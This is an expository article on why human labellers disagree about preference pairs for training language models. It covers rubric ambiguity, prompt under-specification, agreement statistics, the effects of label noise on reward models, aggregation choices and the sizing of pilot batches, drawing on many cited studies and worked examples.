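Even a long rubric can leave many trade-offs unaddressed. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on preferences in language models, notes that when a specification has gaps or contradictions, labellers have to choose between its principles themselves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested this with three model judges, which checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. The researchers read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. In one, a judge accepted a response about financial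 algorithms because it acknowledged uncertainty, while another rejected it for lacking a disclaimer.

### Ten causes in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They kept pairs on which labellers disagreed about the better response, unless every labeller had called a tie or had only a slight preference. HelpSteer2's labellers had scored each response separately, so a one-point difference counted as a slight preference and a larger one as strong. The pairs they kept made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Labellers strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

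The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 of these pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
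| Under-specified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. Their evidence is good enough to reject the idea that disagreement is mostly random error, but the percentages are rough. A share of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points in a sample of 50 and 8 points in a sample of 100. The coders also disagreed with each other about the causes. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 under a strict rule that counted two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and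 0.62.

The selection rule also removed many close calls, which may be why "nearly equal responses" is not on the list. The percentages cover only disputed pairs, but two responses often differ in length, so a coder could probably find a difference in verbosity in many pairs on which labellers agreed.

A developer could write rules for several of these causes, such as how long a response should be, when to use headings and when to refuse. NVIDIA's later rubric includes a rule for how length should count. HelpSteer2's labellers scored verbosity separately from helpfulness, but they still disagreed about length, perhaps because a separate score doesn't settle how much length should affect helpfulness. Labellers can also miss an error even when the rubric explains how serious it is. Differences in taste are even harder to settle with a rule. For example, one disputed prompt asked for a refried-bean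 recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and no reasonable rubric could specify which of two such poems is funnier.

### Ambiguous prompts

Labellers can disagree because the prompt is ambiguous, even when the rubric is clear. In one of the HelpSteer2 pairs, a user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Two labellers with the same idea of helpfulness could disagree about what the user wanted, and a more precise definition of "helpful" would not resolve that disagreement.

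When a prompt is under-specified, the developer can add context, drop the prompt, or write a rule, such as preferring a response that asks what the user means. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested the effect of adding context. Labellers compared responses to under-specified prompts, and some of them also saw details about the user, such as a budget or level of expertise. The responses were the same in both conditions. Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each of three match-ups between models.

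| Models compared | Agreement without context | Agreement with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% |

Agreement, measured as the share of labellers who sided with the majority, rose in all three match-ups, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. Labellers with context also had to check each response against every detail before choosing, so this checking may have helped as much as the context. Missing context was therefore at most a small part of why these labellers disagreed. Agreement between model judges rose by 8–11 points, which was significant.

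The effect was clearer in a larger study of physicians, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). In HealthBench, a test of medical AI, physicians decide whether a response meets a given criterion, and they disagree in 22.5% of cases. The study found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. But the unclear prompts explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

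The choice of criterion explained little more, at 3.6–6.9%. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that rubrics rarely cause disagreement, because the figure measures differences between criteria and would be zero if all 34 were equally vague. A small share of variance can also correspond to differences that matter in practice. At 3.9%, one of the published estimates, disagreement rates would vary across criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 23%. Rates one standard deviation from the average would be about 15% and 31%, and a developer would want to know which criteria were at each level.

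### What improved agreement in HelpSteer2?

Better rubrics appear to have improved agreement in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes low agreement at the start, followed by several improvements. Labellers scored five qualities of each response from 0 to 4, and the table gives agreement as quadratic weighted kappa.

| Quality | At the start | After improvements | Increase |
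|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.241 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.243 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.218 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.123 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.194 |

The team clarified how the rubric applied to edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But they also recruited up to five people per response and kept the three who agreed most. Their supplier removed labellers whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others, and at least two people reviewed every label. Keeping the most similar labels raises kappa even when people label at random, as the coin-toss example showed. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes, so we can't tell how much the clearer rubric contributed.

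Coherence had the lowest kappa both before and after the improvements, which seems to be due to the narrow spread of its scores rather than a definition that was still vague. In the finished dataset, coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 and varied about half as much as helpfulness. When nearly all scores are high, even small disagreements lower kappa a lot. After a final round of filtering, kappa was 0.428 for coherence and 0.791 for helpfulness. Combined with the published spread of scores, these values imply an average squared gap between labellers of roughly 0.48 for coherence and 0.67 for helpfulness, so labellers' scores were probably closer together on coherence despite its much lower kappa.

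Smaller projects often have the same difficulty separating causes. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten people labelled three batches of 50 documents, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Practice, discussion and clearer guidelines could each have contributed, and the last batch may have been easier.

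### Changing only the instructions

To isolate the effect of a rubric, researchers need to give different instructions to similar people who label the same items. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment on hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

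| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Skew can't explain the difference, because the figures imply that chance agreement was similar in all three groups, at 67–72%. Detailed guidelines therefore had a very large effect, while a short definition had no detectable effect.

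The experiment is better evidence of what a rubric can settle than of why people disagree. People in the first group probably disagreed because they held different views about hate speech, and their instructions asked for those views. The detailed guidelines told people to apply the researchers' standard instead. Such disagreement is a reason to write better guidelines if a developer wants one policy applied consistently. If the developer wants to know what people think, the question in the first row was already clear.

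*LMUnit* (2024) includes a smaller experiment on preference pairs, in which fifteen experienced labellers compared responses to 20 queries. One group had no guidance, another graded each response against a five-point quality specification before choosing, and a third answered questions written for each query. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 without guidance, 0.32 with the specification and 0.52 with the query-specific questions.

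The paper also gives overall agreement of 71%, 80% and 86%. The published counts fit groups of five people, with agreement defined as the share who sided with the majority. Without guidance, three queries were unanimous, five split four to one and twelve split three to two, which averages 71%. That is only two points above the 69% that five people would average by tossing coins.

With only 20 queries, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2. The gap between no guidance and special questions is too large to be noise, but the gap between the two kinds of guidance could be noise. Labellers who answered the special questions also had to judge whether responses were accurate and supported by retrieved documents, so they were judging something narrower than overall quality.

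Han and Kim tested whether disagreement can identify the faulty parts of a rubric. Five model judges applied a rubric clause by clause, and an editing model rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the others made little difference. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of rewriting had a clear effect. The wording of the disputed clauses was therefore a modest cause of disagreement in one of the three datasets, at least for model judges. The judges did not come closer to human labellers on any dataset.

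### Lasting differences and missing preferences

Suppose many labellers judge the same pair of responses and split evenly. Half might always prefer one response and half the other, everyone might waver between the two, or nobody might have a preference and the interface forced them to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices from anonymous labellers can't distinguish between these three explanations.

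Repeating the pair and offering a tie give different results in each case:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice | People who call a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other generally measures lasting differences between labellers. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. By this measure, lasting differences account for only 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement. The rest came from people who did not repeat their own labels. A vague rubric can cause both kinds of disagreement, because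 different people can settle on different readings and one person can read it differently on different days.

Ghafouri and colleagues give examples of preferences that people seem to form on the spot. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. These shares don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases.

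A rubric could help with some of these cases. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A rubric could specify how to score neutrality. The greeting gives labellers little basis for a preference, so it is better to leave such items out.

Hiring better-qualified labellers doesn't necessarily prevent disagreement either. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair in MultiPref, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. The choice of labellers still matters, because the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where both the crowdworkers and the experts agreed among themselves.

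The form of the question also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students score responses one at a time and also compare the same responses in pairs, under deliberately generic instructions. Overall agreement was similar, but only about a quarter of the items that strongly divided students in one format did so in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items. However, they did not repeat either format, so some of the low overlap may come from students' own inconsistency.

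### How to find the cause

A developer can narrow down the cause of disagreement with labels that most projects already collect, plus a few repeated pairs. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Look at the table of counts. If raw agreement is high and one label dominates, a low kappa may come from skew, and agreement on the rarer label will be more informative.
2. Calculate agreement separately for each criterion and each type of prompt. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement was 0.503 for law and regulation but only 0.348 for the arts, where taste probably matters more.
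3. Compare each labeller with all the others, and compare how often each one uses each label. When a new person joined the project in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning labellers saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Ties deserve the same check. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some labellers never called a tie and one did so in 25.7% of pairs.
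4. Give each labeller some of the same pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order.
5. Sort the disagreements by what each person chose: the longer response or the shorter one, the refusal or the answer, the cautious claim or the bold one. Random mistakes should go in both directions about equally.
6. Read the labellers' written reasons for the disputed pairs. People may invent a reason afterwards, so reasons work best as a check on a pattern that the labels already show.

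No single check identifies the cause, but some combinations come close.

| Pattern | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agreement is low on one criterion, labellers repeat their own verdicts, and their reasons define a word differently | The rubric leaves the criterion open |
| Labellers repeat their own verdicts and read the rubric the same way, but like different things | Taste or values |
| Agreement is low on certain prompts, and the reasons assume different things about the user | Ambiguous prompts |
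| Labellers change their own verdicts and call many ties when they can | Nearly equal responses, or no settled preference |
| One person disagrees with everyone, and the others agree | Carelessness, lack of expertise or an unusual reading of the rubric |
| Raw agreement is high, kappa is low and one label dominates | Skew |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because in both, each labeller is consistent and the disagreements between labellers follow a pattern. Repeating items doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to ask labellers what they think the criterion means.

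Granqvist and colleagues used several of these checks on their chemistry assistant. Their five experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for completeness, but only 0.12–0.27 for relevance, clarity and scope. On five repeated questions, the experts matched their own earlier labels 82% of the time, so individual inconsistency was not the main problem. For scope, the number of answers each expert marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this spread to different readings of the rubric. Differences in the experts' general strictness could also explain it, and only the experts' reasons would show which is right.

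### Repairing a vague line

Suppose a rubric contains this line: "Prefer the more complete response, but avoid unnecessary length." Labellers A and B judge 100 pairs and agree on 65. The developer finds that in 40 of the pairs, one response is at least twice as long as the other. The labellers agree on 51 of the other 60 pairs, but on only 14 of these 40:

| | B chose longer | B chose shorter | Total for A |
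|---|---|---|---|
| A chose longer | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| A chose shorter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total for B | 12 | 28 | 40 |

In 24 of the 26 disagreements, A chose the longer response and B the shorter one. When the developer repeated ten of these pairs a few weeks later, each labeller gave the same verdict as before on nine. In their reasons, A mentioned completeness and B mentioned padding. Both were following the rubric, which contains two conflicting requirements without ranking them.

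A repaired line could read: "If both responses answer everything the user asked and neither has a serious error, prefer the shorter one. Count extra material in a response's favour only if the user needs it to act on the answer."

Two worked cases can show where the boundary lies. A user asks what oven temperature and cooking time to use for salmon. Response 1 gives both figures in two sentences. Response 2 gives the same figures and adds a sauce recipe and a list of side dishes, so labellers should prefer Response 1. If Response 2 had instead explained how to check that the fish is cooked, they should prefer Response 2. The rubric still needs a clear rule alongside such cases. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found that people given vague instructions produced highly variable labels even when they also saw examples.

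With the new line, the developer has chosen a policy on length, which doesn't mean that B was right before the line was added. Whether to have such a policy depends on what the labels are for.

To test the repair, the developer can randomly give half of a new group of labellers the old line and half the new one, and have everyone judge the same fresh pairs. If disagreements about length mostly disappear only in the group with the new line, the old wording was probably responsible. If they persist in both groups, the labellers may not be reading the rubric, or the new line may still be unclear. If they are rare in both groups, A and B's disagreement may have had more to do with those two people than with the rubric.

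## Does higher agreement mean better preference data?

Higher agreement means better preference data when it comes from labellers making fewer mistakes. A developer can also raise agreement by dropping hard pairs or narrowing the rubric, and neither reliably improves the data. In one 2026 experiment, reward models trained only on pairs with unanimous labels were about as accurate as models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. Some disagreement reflects real differences between people, which a developer may want to keep in the data.

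### From agreement to accuracy

The case for higher agreement rests on the simple model used earlier to set thresholds. If each labeller independently picks the truly better response with probability a, then p_o = a² + (1 − a)² and κ = (2a − 1)². Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √κ)/2

The labellers in the 2020 summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.83, so about one label in six is wrong. The accuracy figure assumes that labellers do better than chance, because labellers who were right only 17% of the time would agree just as often.

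Majority voting should remove many of the errors. A majority of three is right if all three labellers are right (probability a³) or exactly two are (probability 3a²(1 − a)). If a is 0.83, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%.

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but a developer can check the model's prediction that one more judge of equal skill should agree with the majority of three about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues found that a single label matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time and the majority of three labels matched it 77% of the time.

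The prediction is close, but the same result could arise without any right answers. Suppose neither response is truly better, and 83% of people prefer one of them. All the figures above stay the same, but the 92% now measures how often the majority of three people matches the more popular choice.

Real pairs also differ in difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose labellers are always right on 40% of pairs and right 63% of the time on the rest. Two labellers would still agree on 72% of pairs, but their average accuracy would be 78%, and taking the majority vote of three would raise accuracy only to 81%. That vote would match another judge's choice 73% of the time, so the observed 77% is closer to the simple model's prediction.

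Labellers' mistakes may not be independent either. If all three labellers share a habit, their majority vote will show it too. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to agree with the researchers, so agreement with a researcher could partly reflect that training.

### How much do wrong labels cost?

Reward models tolerate many scattered labelling errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) varied the share of wrong labels on two tasks. Below 30% wrong, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

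In the simple model, two labellers agree on 58% of pairs if each is wrong 30% of the time, and on only 52% if each is wrong 40% of the time. The steep losses therefore begin where agreement is barely above the 50% expected by chance. A project with 72% agreement would still gain from fewer errors, but probably not much.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gentle decline. With random noise in 25% of the training labels, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804. Some random labels are correct by chance, so fewer than 25% were wrong.

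These results also suggest that, for estimating a win rate near 50%, it is better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs three times. With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer could label 30,000 pairs once, with about 17% wrong, or 10,000 pairs three times, with about 8% wrong after voting. The value of the data for this estimate is roughly the number of pairs multiplied by (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy of the final label. The 30,000 single labels are worth about as much as 13,200 perfect labels, and the 10,000 majority labels about as much as 7,200. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

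Correcting labels matters more if the data is very noisy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) gives estimated error rates of 15–42% for public preference datasets, although such estimates assume that each pair has one right label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, compared with 69% and 57% when an older reward model was the filter. This is good evidence for the newer filter because it rests on people's judgement rather than the filter's own measure of agreement.

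### Training on the pairs people agree about

Selecting pairs by agreement changes both which comparisons a reward model is trained on and how accurate their labels are. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out labellers with poorer agreement did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them.

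Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explored this further with the same dataset. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a balanced range of agreement or at random. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. They also measured how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order:

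| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one response is much better, so a model trained on those pairs may learn only superficial differences. The results for coherence and relevance fit this explanation, but the high-agreement model was the best at recognising factual consistency. Averaged over the four qualities, the high-agreement model did as well as the balanced model, and the model trained on a random sample did better than both. The clearest finding is that low-agreement pairs make poor training data on their own.

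Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found much the same outside language models. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs, chosen for the highest agreement, for the lowest agreement or at random. A score of 1 meant that it performed as well as a figure trained on the simulator's own reward. For walking, the random set scored 0.87, the high-agreement set 0.56 and the low-agreement set 0.49. The random set also scored higher than the high-agreement set for standing (0.66 to 0.55), but slightly lower for running (1.01 to 1.08). The low-agreement set scored lowest on all three tasks.

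Filtering had less room to improve the data in this study than in most preference projects, because each label was the majority choice of 50 people. If 60% of people favour one of two options, a majority of 50 will pick it about 90% of the time, so even disputed pairs could have fairly reliable labels.

In the same study, agreement rose, but the results of training on people's labels fell behind those from labels calculated from the simulator's reward. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round of labelling to 0.45 in the last. People's labels produced better results than the calculated ones after the first round but worse results after the last, when the scores for standing were 0.61 with people's labels and 0.96 with the calculated ones.

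#### Recent results from language models

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot for social conversation, describes a more direct test. Three people judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on different versions of these labels and tested them on pairs with unanimous labels. One type of model scored each response separately, and the other compared the two responses.

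| Training labels | Accuracy, separate scores | Accuracy, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The three kinds of training data performed almost equally well. The unanimous set must have been smaller than the others, so each pair in it probably contributed more. But a developer who wants only unanimous pairs has to pay for three labels on every pair and discard those on which the labellers disagreed, while the data in the last row needs only one label per pair.

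Agreement mattered more for testing than for training. When the test set used one random label per pair, training changed the measured accuracy of the model with separate scores by about one percentage point at most, so the test would have missed most of the model's improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* limits these conclusions to engagement, which is subjective, and suggests that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

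Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found much larger differences. People in the United States and Germany rated the toxicity of 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per response. The researchers used the ratings to train seven language models in five ways, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 1.

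| Ratings used | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with identical ratings | 0.039 |

The last result is weaker evidence against requiring consensus than it appears. Raters differed on about 85% of responses, so requiring identical ratings would have left only about 260, which may explain most of the poor result. Using every rating also supplied about three times as many training examples as using one rater.

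Averages did much better than one rater's score even though both give one rating per response, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging also cancels random errors, so this result fits the simple error model too.

### Rubrics that do not carry over

A developer can also raise agreement by adding rules to the rubric until labellers converge, but another team might converge on different rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations* with six pairs of researchers. Every pair started with the same one-line definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's response: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair then scored responses from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and wrote a rubric, aiming for an average weighted kappa of 0.7.

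Two pairs of researchers relabelled the same 50 items after each discussion and eventually passed an agreement score of 0.7. The other four pairs labelled new items each time, and none reached 0.7. Agreement is easier on items that a pair has already discussed, so the procedure partly explains the successful pairs' scores.

The rubrics used different criteria. For information content, one pair of researchers looked at how specific the response was, while another counted sentences and checked facts. For humanlikeness, some judged the response alone and others considered the conversation before it. A response that only repeated the user's words could score high under one rubric and low under another.

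Crowdworkers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers then applied the rubrics to 400 items. The table shows the average results for the four rubrics whose authors had moved to new items each time.

| Quality | Agreement under the same rubric | Agreement across rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

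The problem is clearest for the rubric with the highest agreement on information content. Workers who used it agreed at 0.54 among themselves but at only 0.15–0.20 with workers using the other three rubrics. However, workers using another of the rubrics agreed less among themselves (0.16) than with workers using different ones (0.20–0.27).

Lee and colleagues studied scores for single responses, so the effect on preference pairs could be smaller. A developer can still use their experiment as a check by having two teams write rubrics independently from the same goal. If the teams' labels differ, at least one rubric contains choices that the goal did not determine.

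### Should a developer remove disagreement?

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a defect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when people disagree for valid reasons, the method of combining their labels determines which interpretations a model can still learn from.

Majority voting makes this concrete. Suppose 30% of labellers consistently prefer shorter responses, the other 70% prefer longer ones, and the developer assigns people to pairs at random:

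| Method | Final labels that favour the shorter response |
|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30% |
| Majority of three | 22% |
| Majority of five | 16% |
| Three labels, unanimous pairs only | 7% |

Each step down the table improves the data if the 30% are mistakes, but if they come from people with different needs, it removes more of those people's preferences. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases.

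A developer can reply that some decisions need a single policy. A model must either answer a dangerous request or refuse it, and labellers who apply different standards will teach it an inconsistent rule. Röttger and colleagues call labelling prescriptive when people apply a standard set by someone else, and descriptive when people record their own beliefs. Röttger and colleagues recommend that developers explicitly choose one approach and document it.

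This reply is convincing for safety rules and factual standards, but weaker for length or humour, where a model could adapt to different users. It also implies that the labels measure how well people followed the policy, so high agreement is not evidence that they like it.

A developer that uses one policy for training can still keep a record of labellers' disagreement by training on one set of labels and releasing the individual ones for others to study. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares preference data to court rulings, in which a majority decides the case and the dissenting judges' opinions stay on record.

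### Keeping every label

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so adding the minority's labels to the training data is not enough to make it represent the minority's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, that response gets the higher score, and further training pushes the language model towards it.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a range of opinions. It gives each response an average score and a variance, which is larger when people are likely to differ. For a pair of responses, these produce a bell curve of possible score differences. Differences of less than 0.5 either way count as a tie, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and larger ones as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curve so that the predicted share of each label matches its share among the labels people gave.

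The researchers tested whether the models could pick the response people preferred and detect pairs on which people strongly disagreed. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
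|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| One score, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance, every label | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

Detection improved over the model trained on majority labels by 0.16 on MultiPref, with no loss of accuracy, and by 0.10 on HelpSteer2. Another model, which predicted the distribution of people's ratings from 1 to 5, reached a detection score of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy fell to 0.659. Keeping every label without changing the model did not help (middle row).

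An AUROC of 0.615 is only modestly better than guessing, so a developer couldn't rely on this model to find most of the divided pairs. The model could help a developer choose pairs for extra labelling or special treatment. Zhang and colleagues did not show that using it to train a language model improves the language model's responses.

They did use a similar model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test scored by a model judge. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying with a request and refusing it. In all 21, the judge preferred the response that complied. A developer who consistently applies a cautious policy could therefore score worse on such a test, even where people are split over which response is better.

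Another option is to keep every label but give some people's labels less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each labeller's reliability during training. On MultiPref, it rated most labellers as reliable and gave a smaller group's labels less weight. The resulting language models did better on an automated test than those from standard training. But this kind of method can mistake unusual tastes for unreliability, so a developer should check the low-weighted labellers with repeated pairs and written reasons, as described earlier, before accepting the weights.

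## How should a pilot batch be sized, run and used?

A pilot batch is a small set of pairs that several labellers judge independently before production begins, so that the developer can test the rubric and the labellers. For a balanced two-way choice, 100 pairs can expose a serious fault in the rubric, but showing that agreement is high enough to start usually takes 200 to 400. Skewed tasks need more pairs, or a batch with extra rare cases. After each change to the rubric, the developer should measure agreement again on pairs the labellers have not seen.

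### What a late correction costs

Labellers for *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, spent about three minutes on each pair and earned $16 an hour, which comes to $0.80 per preference label.

At $0.80 a label, 20,000 pairs with one label each cost $16,000. A pilot with two labellers, 100 pairs in the first round and 200 in the second, takes 600 labels and costs $480. A developer that skips the pilot might discover halfway through production that the rubric doesn't cover a common trade-off. If the fault could affect any pair, the developer has to replace 10,000 labels, which costs $8,000. The pilot is worth its price if it has more than a 6% chance of catching such a fault. If the fault affects only a fifth of the pairs and the developer can identify them, relabelling costs $1,600 and the break-even chance is 30%. These figures exclude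 the delay and the researchers' time.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend pilots for the same reason, since a late change to the guidelines can force a project to relabel earlier material. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project, which clarified its rubric during labelling, eventually excluded about half of its labels. Much of that was the filtering described earlier, so the share that a pilot could have saved is unknown.

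### How many pairs?

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how precise a kappa from N pairs will be:

standard error of κ ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o)/N)/(1 − p_e)

The top line is the standard error of raw agreement, which measures how much p_o would typically vary from one random batch to another. Dividing by 1 − p_e converts it to the kappa scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With balanced labels and 75% raw agreement, kappa is 0.5 and the margins are:

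| Pairs | Margin on raw agreement | Margin on kappa | Interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | ±0.24 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±0.17 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±0.12 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±0.08 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Fifty pairs can't distinguish a weak project from a strong one. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Adding a third labeller can give the same precision with fewer labels in total. In the same example, 100 pairs with three labels each give a margin of about ±0.13. Two labellers would need 180 pairs to match that, or 360 labels instead of 300. Having three labels per pair also helps to show who disagrees with whom.

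The interval accounts for chance in which pairs entered the batch, but not in which people labelled them. If two people label the whole pilot and 200 people do the production work, even a narrow interval describes only the agreement between those two. Spreading the pilot over eight or ten of the intended labellers is safer.

#### Where the simple formula fails

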